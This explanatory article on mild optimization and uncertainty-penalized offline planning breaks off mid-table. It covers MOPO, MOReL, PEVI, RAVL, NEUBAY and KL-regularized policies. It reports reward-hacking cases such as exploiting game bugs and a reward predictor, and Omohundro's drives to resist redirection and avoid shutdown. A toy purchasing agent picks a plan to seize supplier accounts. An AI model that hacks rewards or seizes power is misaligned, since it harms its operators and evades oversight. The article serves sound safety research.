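# Uncertainty-penalized planning as a form of mild optimization

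## Planners, world models, objectives and reference distributions

Uncertainty-penalized planning is a way to choose actions with an imperfect model of the world. A planner predicts the result of each available plan, scores it, subtracts a penalty that grows with its uncertainty about the prediction, and takes the plan with the highest remaining score. This is one form of mild optimization, which means pursuing an objective without searching for its extreme maximum. Other forms keep an agent's behavior close to that of a trusted reference, or use quantilization, which picks at random from the better part of what the reference would do. All of these methods are motivated by the same problem, which is that the harder a planner searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to choose a plan whose score is wrong.

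### How a planner chooses

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next. For example, if a software agent buys supplies for a company, the state records warehouse stock, open orders, the budget and who can log in to which accounts. Actions include asking for a quote, placing an order and signing a contract. The reward might count goods that arrive on time, minus their cost.

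A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their sum, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because outcomes depend partly on chance, planners compare policies by their expected return. A plan is a simple kind of policy in which the actions are fixed at the outset.

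A planner outside a textbook knows neither the true transition probabilities nor everything its designers value. It works from a world model, which is its learned prediction of what follows each action, and from an objective, the reward or utility function by which it scores the predicted outcomes. Designers rarely manage to write down all they care about, so what the planner maximizes is a proxy reward, as opposed to the true value for which the proxy stands in. Write J(π; M, R) for the expected return of policy π when events follow the model M and the reward function R does the scoring. The planner then picks

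arg max over π of J(π; M, R),

that is, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward according to its own model.

Most optimization is some variant of this "arg max", as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what makes agents hard to formalize. Their idealized case is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a planner that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the whole mixture. AIXI is uncomputable, and it is not part of the environment it plans for. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot hold the true environment in full as a hypothesis, and its world model will always contain some error.

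A reference distribution is a trusted distribution over actions, plans or policies, and a designer can limit how far the agent departs from it. When it takes the form of a policy, it is called the reference policy. For the purchasing agent, it could come from records of what the company's human buyers have done. The designer trusts the distribution as a whole. Demski and Garrabrant ask only for confidence that its average error is below some threshold, with no estimate of the error at any single point. They compare it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random draw is very likely safe, although no particular apple is guaranteed to be. The arg max above has no term for the reference distribution, so an ordinary planner gives a plan that human buyers use every day no advantage over one that none of them would try.

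### Two errors that hard search exploits

A plan can earn a score it does not deserve because the model wrongly predicts a good outcome. It can also do so when the model predicts correctly and the objective wrongly scores the outcome as good. Let T stand for the true course of events and V for true value. The amount by which the planner overrates a policy is J(π; M, R) − J(π; T, V), and it splits exactly into two parts:

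model error = J(π; M, R) − J(π; T, R)

objective error = J(π; T, R) − J(π; T, V)

Model error is the difference between predicted and real events under the same scoring, while objective error is the difference between the proxy and what the designers wanted for the same events.

A route planner that sends a truck toward a demolished bridge because its map is old has made a model error, since its objective of keeping trips short was sound. The older literature on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, has many examples of objective error. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) mentions an agent that died on purpose to avoid a video game level where points were at first harder to earn, and another that exploited a learned reward predictor by volleying a Pong ball indefinitely. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning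 Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a game-playing system that finds bugs in the game and uses them to get huge scores. This is also an objective error, because the system correctly predicts the points it will get, but the programmers wanted something else.

The two errors also differ in whether the agent can discover them from experience. If it acts on a false prediction, it doesn't receive the reward it expected and can correct its model. Acting on a bad objective still produces the expected reward, so the agent's data contain no sign that anyone is unhappy.

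Search tends to find these errors, even though most plans may be free of them, because it selects the plans with the highest estimates. Suppose a hundred plans are equally good and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the hundred is too high by about 2.5 on average, and the highest of a thousand by about 3.2. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls surprising scores back toward typical values, removes this expected overestimate if the calculation is feasible and the prior includes something close to the truth. Neither is a safe assumption for a learned world model.

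They worry more about a case they call extremal, where optimization pushes into a region in which the proxy and the goal no longer correlate at all. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem, because it never reaches that region. A good prior would help in principle, but they ask whether a prior should be trusted to catch flaws in proposals that a search has tuned to score well under that same prior. Elsewhere they sketch an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts on them, in which the acting part becomes capable enough to mislead the part that forms beliefs. They concede that real systems do not divide so neatly into agents with their own goals. But an arg max can favor plans that exploit the model's errors without any such conflict between parts, because it returns whichever plan the model rates highest, whether or not the rating is accurate.

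When a proxy fails under optimization pressure, it is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in reward models, which learn from human judgments how to score an AI system's behavior. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they found that as an agent optimized harder against such a model, the proxy score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. The experiment used a second, fixed reward model in place of human judges to measure "true" performance, so applying the result to what people actually want is an inference.

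Later work has tried to establish when the fall occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, and harder optimization as a higher minimum proxy score that a plan must reach. In the weak form of the law, proxy and goal lose their correlation as the minimum rises, and further effort may gain nothing. In the strong form, the expected value of the goal declines. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which of these happens depends on the tails of the distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. Across the distributions studied there, optimization stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier by comparison, optimization becomes useless and then harmful, intuitively because most of the top-scoring plans are then ones whose proxy scores overstate the goal.

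A better world model does not correct a wrong objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) isolate the objective error by assuming an agent that knows its true environment and maximizes a proxy reward over outcomes. Under their conditions, virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designers supply a prohibitive amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behavior is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software might cause minor problems if it acted at random, but it would need real competence even to get a code change accepted, let alone do serious harm. They also prove that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. The theorems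 hold only under their stated conditions, but they make it hard to argue that an accurate world model is enough.

### Where the term "mild optimization" comes from

The term "mild optimization" came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning AI with human intentions. Yudkowsky (2016), in notes to a talk he gave at Stanford on 5 May that year, pointed readers to an introduction to the idea on Arbital, a site of technical explanations. The same notes list the proposal by Taylor and colleagues as forthcoming, so the Arbital entry, *Mild optimization*, seems to have come first. The entry's example is an AI system whose operators ask it to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without going on to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. Mild optimization is also called "soft optimization".

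Taylor and colleagues framed this as the research problem of designing systems that achieve a goal pretty well and then stop, rather than using more resources to pursue the absolute optimum. They argued that many AI systems of 2016 were mild optimizers only because they were weak, and that this protection would fade as the systems improved. They cited as precedents early stopping, in which engineers halt training before a model fits its data too closely, and computer games whose designers limit how far ahead the machine player searches. They knew of no good way to measure how hard a system is optimizing, so it was unclear how to penalize it for optimizing too hard.

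Giving an agent a modest goal does not solve the problem. Suppose the objective is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats one with a 0.999 chance, and a maximizer will go to great lengths for the difference. Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing instead, which means accepting any plan that meets a threshold. Taylor and colleagues responded with the example of an agent that must make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which would easily meet the threshold. Bostrom had already acknowledged this flaw in satisficing.

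### Power-seeking

These writers worry most about extreme plans that gain control. Informally, power-seeking means moving to states from which an agent could achieve many different goals. Money, computing power, access rights and staying switched on are useful for almost any purpose, so a planner may pursue them even if its objective doesn't mention them. Taylor and colleagues take a list of such incentives from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that most objectives give an agent reason to keep others from redirecting it, to avoid destruction, to acquire resources and use them more efficiently, and to improve its own thinking. In the Stanford talk, of which MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript, Yudkowsky compared this to taking a ride to the airport, which you do whether you are going to Toronto or Tokyo, and not because you like the ride. Turner later formalized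 the idea for Markov decision processes.

Taylor and colleagues note that an agent might treat its operators very carefully if it is unsure which goal it should pursue and believes that only they know. They warn that this caution would only mask the agent's incentives to gain control, which would return immediately if it became confident of the wrong goal.

### A purchasing agent with four plans

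A small example with made-up figures shows the difference between the two errors. The purchasing agent can choose among four plans. The reference distribution describes how often the company's human buyers would choose each plan. The variable u is the agent's estimate of the error in its world model, in the same units as reward.

| Plan | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value | Model uncertainty u |
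|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Skilled | 0.098999 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Takeover | 0.001 | 12 | −100 | 0.5 |
| Glitch | 0.000001 | 50 | 0 | 20 |

In the Routine plan, the agent reorders from the usual suppliers. In Skilled, it compares offers and negotiates. In Takeover, it seizes control of the supplier accounts and can then set prices and delivery dates as it likes. The world model predicts the results of Takeover correctly, but the objective rewards cheap, punctual deliveries however the agent gets them, so the whole overestimate of 112 is objective error. Takeover is also the power-seeking plan, since control of the accounts would serve nearly any purchasing target the company might set. Glitch relies on an error in the world model, which predicts that a certain malformed order will bring in a fortune in free goods. In reality the supplier's system rejects the order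 and nothing arrives, so the whole overestimate of 50 is model error. The agent estimates this error at 20, which is too low but still forty times its estimate of the model error for Takeover.

An unrestricted planner picks glitch because it has the highest proxy value, 50, but the company gets nothing from it. A plan drawn at random from the reference distribution would have an average true value of about 5.19, and the best plan on the list, skilled, has a true value of 8.

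If engineers repair the world model but not the objective, the score for glitch drops to 0 and the planner picks takeover, the next-highest plan. Takeover has a true value of −100, so the repair leaves the company far worse off. If they repair the objective but not the model, the score for takeover drops to −100 and the planner still picks glitch. The planner chooses skilled only if they make both repairs.

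Designers can rarely count on both repairs, so they limit the planner. Some limits express model conservatism, which is caution about what will happen. Others express objective conservatism, which is caution about whether an outcome's score is right. Takeover and skilled have the same u, so the agent is equally sure of what a seizure and a negotiation would bring. This raises the question of which limits stop glitch and which stop takeover.

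## Planning with a penalty for model uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty guards against plans like glitch, whose high scores come from bad predictions. Researchers developed it for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. Model errors are especially harmful there because the agent cannot correct them through new experience while it learns.

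A model learned from a fixed dataset is usually accurate in situations like those in the data and becomes less accurate further from them. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses a plan because of these errors.

### How the penalty works

*MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) gave the penalty a simple form that many later algorithms share.

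The method starts by fitting an ensemble of several world models to the same data. In MOPO, the models are neural networks trained independently. Each takes a state and an action and returns a normal distribution over the next state and reward, which gives a best guess and a spread around it.

The ensemble then provides u(s,a), an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s. One common estimate is the disagreement between the networks' mean predictions. Where data are plentiful, the networks have all been fitted to the same observations, so their predictions should be close. Far from the data, their predictions can diverge. MOPO instead uses the largest spread of outcomes that any single network predicts. Yu and colleagues wanted u to reflect randomness in the world as well as lack of data, so MOPO can also penalize an action with random outcomes even when the model predicts their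 probabilities accurately.

The planner subtracts the penalty from the reward at every step,

penalized reward = r(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where λ sets how much predicted reward the agent gives up to avoid one unit of estimated error. From here on it plans as usual, with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, treating the penalized reward as if it were the real one. In practice, MOPO generates short simulated runs called rollouts, which start from recorded states, and trains the policy on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps.

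### Why the penalized return is a lower bound

The case for the penalty rests on a proof that, under certain conditions, a policy really earns at least as much as the penalized model predicts. As before, J(π; M, R) is the return that model M predicts for policy π, and J(π; T, R) is the return that π would really earn under the same reward function R. Let W(s) be the real expected return of π from state s onward. An error in predicting the next state s′ matters only if it changes the expected value of W:

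G(s,a) = E[W(s′) when M supplies s′] − E[W(s′) when T supplies s′].

Now imagine a run in which the model decides what happens for the first j steps and reality decides the rest. With j = 0 this gives the true return, and as j grows without limit it gives the predicted return. Going from j to j + 1 hands a single transition from reality to the model, which changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at that transition. Adding up all the changes gives

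J(π; M, R) − J(π; T, R) = γ · E[G(s₀,a₀) + γG(s₁,a₁) + γ²G(s₂,a₂) + …],

where the states and actions are those that π visits in the model.

A planner can't compute G, because W depends on the true dynamics. It can use an upper limit instead. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, W is never larger than r_max/(1 − γ), so G is at most this number times the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. (The distance here is total variation, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same events.) Suppose that u(s,a) is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a u an admissible error estimator. Setting λ = γr_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalty at least as large as the harm the model error could do at each step, and therefore

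J(π; T, R) ≥ J(π; M, R − λu).

This λ can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it is 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 reduces the reward at that step by 0.99, nearly the maximum. Yu and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, and advise a larger value if u underestimates the true error and a smaller one if u overestimates it.

The lower bound also leads to a guarantee for the policy that the planner learns. Let ε(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along the path of π in the model. The model can understate the true return of π by at most λε(π), and the penalty takes away another λε(π). The penalized return of every policy is therefore at least its true return minus 2λε(π). The learned policy π̂ has the highest penalized return of all, and its true return is at least that high, so

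J(π̂; T, R) ≥ J(π; T, R) − 2λε(π) for every policy π.

π̂ should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model ought to be accurate along that policy's path. It can do much better if a better policy exists that stays where u is small. If the model is perfect and u is zero everywhere, π̂ is optimal.

Experiments in 2020 gave some support to this. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated robot that had learned to run, and changed the rewards so that the task was to jump while running. MOPO reached an average return of about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best run in the data and 2,971 for the same kind of planner without a penalty. In another task, a four-legged robot that had learned to move straight ahead had to move at an angle. MOPO scored 2,531, and the planner without a penalty scored about 14. But MOPO did poorly on some data from a single half-trained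 policy, perhaps because such data vary too little to train a good model.

The proof depends on using the same R throughout, so it limits the model error but not the objective error. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the theory behind both MOPO and MOReL, a similar method from the same year, assumes the reward function is known. For agents that must learn to predict rewards, Yu and colleagues describe an extension that treats the reward as part of the next state, so that u also covers errors in predicting it. The extension doesn't help if the agent predicts the reward correctly but the reward is a poor proxy. Yu and colleagues list the difficulty of specifying a reward that matches human objectives among the remaining risks.

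### The purchasing agent with a penalty

The made-up example of the purchasing agent shows what this condition means in practice. With λ = 5, the four plans score as follows.

| Plan | Proxy reward | Model uncertainty u | Penalty 5u | Penalized score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Skilled | 8 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Takeover | 12 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | −100 |
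| Glitch | 50 | 20 | 100 | −50 | 0 |

The penalty rules out glitch, and the planner picks takeover. The lower bound holds, because takeover actually earns a proxy reward of 12, more than 9.5. But the company ends up with a true value of −100, whereas glitch would have done it no harm.

Changing λ doesn't help. Below about 1.95 the planner picks glitch, and from there up to 17.5 it picks takeover. Above 17.5 it picks routine, which has the smallest u. It never picks skilled, because skilled and takeover have the same u and takeover always scores 4 higher. A strong enough penalty prevents the takeover here, but it also stops the agent from negotiating.

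If the agent were less sure of what a takeover would bring, with u = 3, takeover would score −3 and the agent would choose skilled. The choice switches at u = 1.3, where takeover's score of 12 − 5u equals skilled's 5.5. So whether this penalty stops a takeover depends on how well the agent can predict its outcome, and a better world model makes a takeover more likely.

### Hard limits and counts

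MOPO lets an agent take uncertain actions but reduces the reward for them. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) proposed a stricter rule that sorts every pair of state and action into known and unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's prediction is within a distance α of the truth. In the altered model, any unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the practical version counts a pair as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold.

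Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this altered problem exceeds its true return by at most a small amount, which shrinks as the model gets more accurate on known pairs and starting states. The true return can be much higher than the return in the altered problem, because a good policy scores badly there if it soon enters unknown territory. This part of the gap is proportional to the average of γ^τ, where τ is the step at which the policy first enters unknown territory. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.90 for entry at step 10 and 0.007 for entry at step 500. Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty has an advantage here because it lets an agent take a few risky actions and return to familiar states without ending the run.

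Recent planners still use hard limits, but the consequences of crossing them differ. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a planner, MC-ETM, that ends a simulated run as soon as it enters an uncertain region and gives it zero reward from then on. This is mathematically equivalent to planning in a problem like MOReL's, with zero in place of the large negative reward. Zero reward deters an agent only if it could expect a positive total reward from continuing. If every further step gave a negative reward, the agent would have an incentive to end the run by entering an uncertain region.

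For the purchasing agent, any threshold between 0.5 and 20 rules out glitch but allows takeover, which the agent then chooses because its full score of 12 is the highest remaining. A threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 rules out both takeover and skilled.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyzed a penalty that comes from counting data. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backward from the last step of a task. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the data, subtracts an amount Γ that is large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability, and picks the action with the highest result. When states and actions form a finite list, Γ has a simple form:

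Γ(s,a) = β / √(N(s,a) + 1),

where N(s,a) is how often the pair occurs in the data at that step, and β sets the strength. An action with no records has a penalty of β, while one with 99 records has a penalty of β/10. Agents that learn by trial and error often add a bonus of this kind to encourage exploration. PEVI subtracts it.

Jin and colleagues explain the need for the penalty with a version of the optimizer's curse. If an agent has tried one action a thousand times and another only once, the average for the second is much noisier, so it can easily be the higher of the two by luck. They call this spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the choice and the error in the estimate. With the penalty, PEVI's shortfall from the optimal policy is, with high probability, at most twice the sum of the Γ's along the optimal policy's own path, so poor data about inferior actions no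 longer matter. For problems where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the size of the problem.

This guarantee assumes that the rewards in the dataset come from the reward function that defines success, so "optimal" here means optimal according to the proxy. For the purchasing agent, the optimal action by that measure is a takeover, and PEVI should learn to choose it if the dataset contains enough records of takeovers.

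Another made-up calculation shows the effect of the amount of data. Suppose the company has a million recorded decisions in the proportions of the reference distribution, including 98,999 skilled purchases and 1,000 takeovers. With β = 200, and leaving glitch aside, skilled scores 7.4 and takeover 5.7, so the count-based penalty stops the takeover, but only because takeovers are rare. With a hundred times as many records in the same proportions and the same β, skilled scores 7.9 and takeover 11.4, so the penalty no longer stops it. Takeovers are as rare and as harmful as before, but the agent now has enough examples to be confident about the proxy reward they bring.

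### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

All of these guarantees need an error estimate that is large enough wherever the model is wrong, and an ensemble may not provide one. Its networks learn from the same data and usually have the same design, so they can make the same mistake. For instance, if the data leave out an important cause, every network may fill the gap in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

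Yu and colleagues concede that MOPO's estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but defend it because it works well enough in practice. The spread a network predicts can recover the true randomness of the world only if the network's assumed form is correct. They also warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates for unfamiliar situations, a policy may behave unpredictably in them.

The purchasing agent can tolerate some underestimation of the error. For glitch, u is 20, well below the true error of 50, but multiplying by λ = 5 gives a penalty of 100, which is more than enough to keep glitch from winning. Glitch wins whenever u is below 8.1. If the networks agreed more closely and u were 2, for example, it would score 40 and win easily. A planner that searches many plans is likely to find such cases if they exist, since a plan with a large error in its favor and a small u gets one of the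 highest penalized scores.

### The edge-of-reach problem

A more accurate model should help all of these planners. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. They used nine datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Using the true dynamics removes model uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and the newer method MOBILE are zero and the methods become identical.

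On five of the nine datasets, the score fell 84% to 96% below what MOBILE had achieved with a learned model. The score for a one-legged robot called Hopper dropped from 106.6 to 17.2 on data from a half-trained policy. The score for the two-legged Walker2d dropped from 115.2 to 7.7 on a mixture of data from half-trained and expert policies. Scores barely changed on two of the three datasets for the HalfCheetah robot.

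Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts. These algorithms learn a value Q(s,a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward, by repeating the update

Q(s,a) ← r + γQ(s′,a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy would take there. Each estimate thus relies on another, which is known as bootstrapping. Because model errors build up over a rollout, practical planners stop after k steps, often no more than five. Some states may then be within reach at step k but at no earlier step, whatever the policy does. Such an edge-of-reach state appears in updates as s′ and never as s. The algorithm keeps using its value and never corrects it. If the value happens to be too high, the policy moves toward that state, and the overestimate spreads to every state on the way.

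The measurements fit this explanation better than they fit model exploitation. Without a penalty, Q-values grew beyond 10¹⁰. Model error could account for this only if the model predicted rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but its predicted rewards on Walker2d averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones. Sims and colleagues also built a simple environment in which a point moves around a plane. When they used the true dynamics but rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the agent ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying correct values for the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

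The paper's method, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next state. This makes value estimates more conservative where training could never check them. With error-free dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets.

The result weakens the benchmark evidence for uncertainty penalties, but it doesn't refute MOPO's theorem, which assumes that the planner finds the best policy of the penalized problem. Truncated rollouts break that assumption. MOPO's penalty tends to be larger where RAVL's Q-functions disagree, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets, so it may have worked partly by keeping the agent away from edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models are unusually accurate on the standard benchmarks. Where models are worse, model error and the edge-of-reach problem could occur together.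 In their tests with camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

### Planning without the penalty

If short rollouts cause the overestimation, another remedy is to make them longer. Ni, Derman and colleagues do this and drop the penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026). They describe the usual approach as planning for the worst, or nearly the worst, of the models that fit the data. Their agent, NEUBAY, instead maximizes its average return over an ensemble of 100 models, which approximates a Bayesian probability distribution over possible environments. It also uses the history of the current episode to infer which model is closest to the truth and adapt.

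An example with two slot machines illustrates the Bayesian agent's advantage. The data cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time, and the ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about the second. An agent with a strong enough uncertainty penalty plays the first machine forever, however good the second is. The Bayesian agent tries the second machine briefly and then commits to the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse but gains a lot if it is much better.

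Long rollouts reduce overestimation because the doubtful Q-value at the end counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. NEUBAY's rollouts often run for 64 to 512 steps. To stop errors from building up, it ends a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset. It applies no penalty for crossing this limit and uses its own estimate of the return from that point on. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit so that rollouts ended sooner, the average score on the D4RL robot tasks fell from 80.1 to as little as 22.5.

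Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY comes close to the best conservative methods on some benchmarks and falls far behind on others.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Leading conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit, object manipulation (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo, best with a world model) |
| AntMaze, maze navigation (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ, best with a world model) |

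NEUBAY has the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains are statistically significant. Its results depend heavily on the data. It is among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage, where the recorded behavior varies little. This last group includes most of the mazes and the NeoRL data from better-trained policies. On Hopper data from a half-trained policy, NEUBAY scores 54.2, while the conservative method MoMo scores 110.8.

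Ni and colleagues also put the penalty back into NEUBAY and changed nothing else, which tests the penalty more fairly than comparing whole systems. A light penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL locomotion average (80.4 against 80.1), while the heaviest reduced it to 57.4. On the Hopper data just mentioned, a suitable penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, even the lightest penalty lowered scores substantially, so the lack of a penalty can't explain NEUBAY's poor results there. The best strength varied between datasets, and Ni and colleagues tuned their other settings by testing in the true environment, which is common in this field but impossible for someone who has only a fixed dataset.

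These scores are average rewards in simulators, where a robot that falls over starts again. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings, and they recommend their method for cases where it is acceptable for the agent to adapt after deployment. Adapting would correct only the purchasing agent's model error. Without a penalty, the agent would probably try glitch once, learn that it fails, and then choose takeover.

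## Policies kept close to the behavior in the data

An uncertainty penalty lets the purchasing agent seize the supplier accounts because the agent's world model predicts the result well, even though human buyers almost never do such a thing. Behavior regularization takes that rarity into account by penalizing or capping the distance between the agent's policy and the reference policy ρ, which is the policy that produced the data. Its effect on rare plans depends on how the designer measures that distance.

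### Allowing any action in the data

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn Q-values from a fixed dataset without a world model. Bootstrapping causes errors here too, because training never corrects the estimated value of an action that the dataset doesn't contain. In one test, an agent trained on expert recordings of the HalfCheetah robot predicted very high returns but earned negative ones, and a larger dataset did not solve the problem.

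Their method, BEAR, limits the agent to the support of the data. In its formal version,

π(a|s) = 0 whenever ρ(a|s) < ε,

so the agent may not take an action that the reference policy takes with a probability below ε. It may take any other action as often as it likes. Kumar and colleagues chose this rule because staying close to the reference probabilities can be too restrictive. If the data come from a policy that acts almost at random, an agent that must stay close to it will also act almost at random, even when the data are good enough to learn something much better. The choice of ε involves a tradeoff. A low threshold is more likely to leave a good policy available, but it also lets the agent reach states where the data are thin and its estimates poor.

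Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) use support in a similar way in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm gives every action outside the data a value slightly below that of the best action in the data, so the agent always prefers the one in the data. They prove that the ideal version does at least as well as the policy that produced the data. For an algorithm that limits the KL divergence between the learned policy and the one that produced the data, their guarantee allows a loss proportional to the square root of that limit. Both results take the reward function as given, as do the guarantees for uncertainty penalties.

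For the purchasing agent, a threshold between one in a million and one in a thousand rules out the glitch plan but allows the takeover plan. The agent then chooses takeover every time, because it has the highest proxy reward of the remaining plans. A threshold of 1% rules out both and leaves the skilled plan, which is the best on the list. But to set that threshold, the company would have to know roughly how often takeovers occur, and it would lose every good plan that is equally rare. If support means anything the data contain, as it often does, a larger dataset can only add to the plans the agent may choose.

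### Making rare actions costly

The alternative is to limit density, meaning how much more often the agent takes an action than the reference policy does. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)),

which is the average logarithm of the density ratio under the new policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An agent that always chose routine would have a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from the human buyers. The figure is 2.3 for always choosing skilled, 6.9 for takeover and 13.8 for glitch.

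These penalties depend on the proportions in the data, not on the number of records. The KL penalty for takeover would be the same with a million records as with a hundred million, whereas the count-based penalty stopped takeover with a million but not with a hundred million. A limit on density can therefore restrain behavior that is well documented but rare.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) puts many such methods into a common framework called BRAC. It subtracts a penalty equal to α times a chosen distance between the agent's policy and the policy that produced the data. In one version, the agent subtracts this penalty at every future step when it estimates values, so it avoids states where it would later have to depart from the data. In the other, it estimates values as usual and applies the penalty only when it updates its policy.

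Wu and colleagues compared these choices on four simulated robots, each with five datasets of a million steps. They included BEAR, which in practice replaces the support rule with a statistical distance between samples from the two policies and raises α whenever that distance exceeds a threshold. With the recommended threshold, α kept rising throughout training, implying that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint, so BEAR was effectively applying a large penalty for distance. A fixed α was simpler and did slightly better. They also tried measuring distance with KL divergence and two alternatives, and *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that none had a consistent advantage.

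### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single choice among plans, the effect of a KL penalty can be worked out exactly. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

F(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖ρ),

where E_π means the average when plans come from π, and β is the amount of expected reward that the agent must gain to justify one nat of divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of the solution. First define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

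p(a) = ρ(a)·exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now write out the KL divergence of any policy π from p:

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖ρ) − E_π[r]/β + log Z.

Rearranging gives

F(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So F is highest when π = p, or

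π(a) ∝ ρ(a)·exp(r(a)/β).

The odds of one plan over another equal the ratio of their probabilities in the reference distribution, multiplied by e (about 2.7) for every β units by which the first plan's reward exceeds the second's. A plan with zero reference probability stays at zero, but any other plan can become likely if its reward is high enough.

With β = 2 and no uncertainty penalty, the purchasing agent chooses glitch with probability 99.98%. Choosing glitch every time incurs a KL penalty of 2 × 13.8 = 27.6, which leaves 22.4 of its proxy reward of 50, far more than any other plan could score. The KL penalty accounts for how rare glitch is but not for how suspicious a predicted reward of 50 is.

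Suppose the engineers remove glitch by other means, for example with an uncertainty penalty strict enough to forbid it, and leave the other proxy rewards as they are. The policy then looks like this:

| Plan | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Probability with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.9 | 5 | 65.4% |
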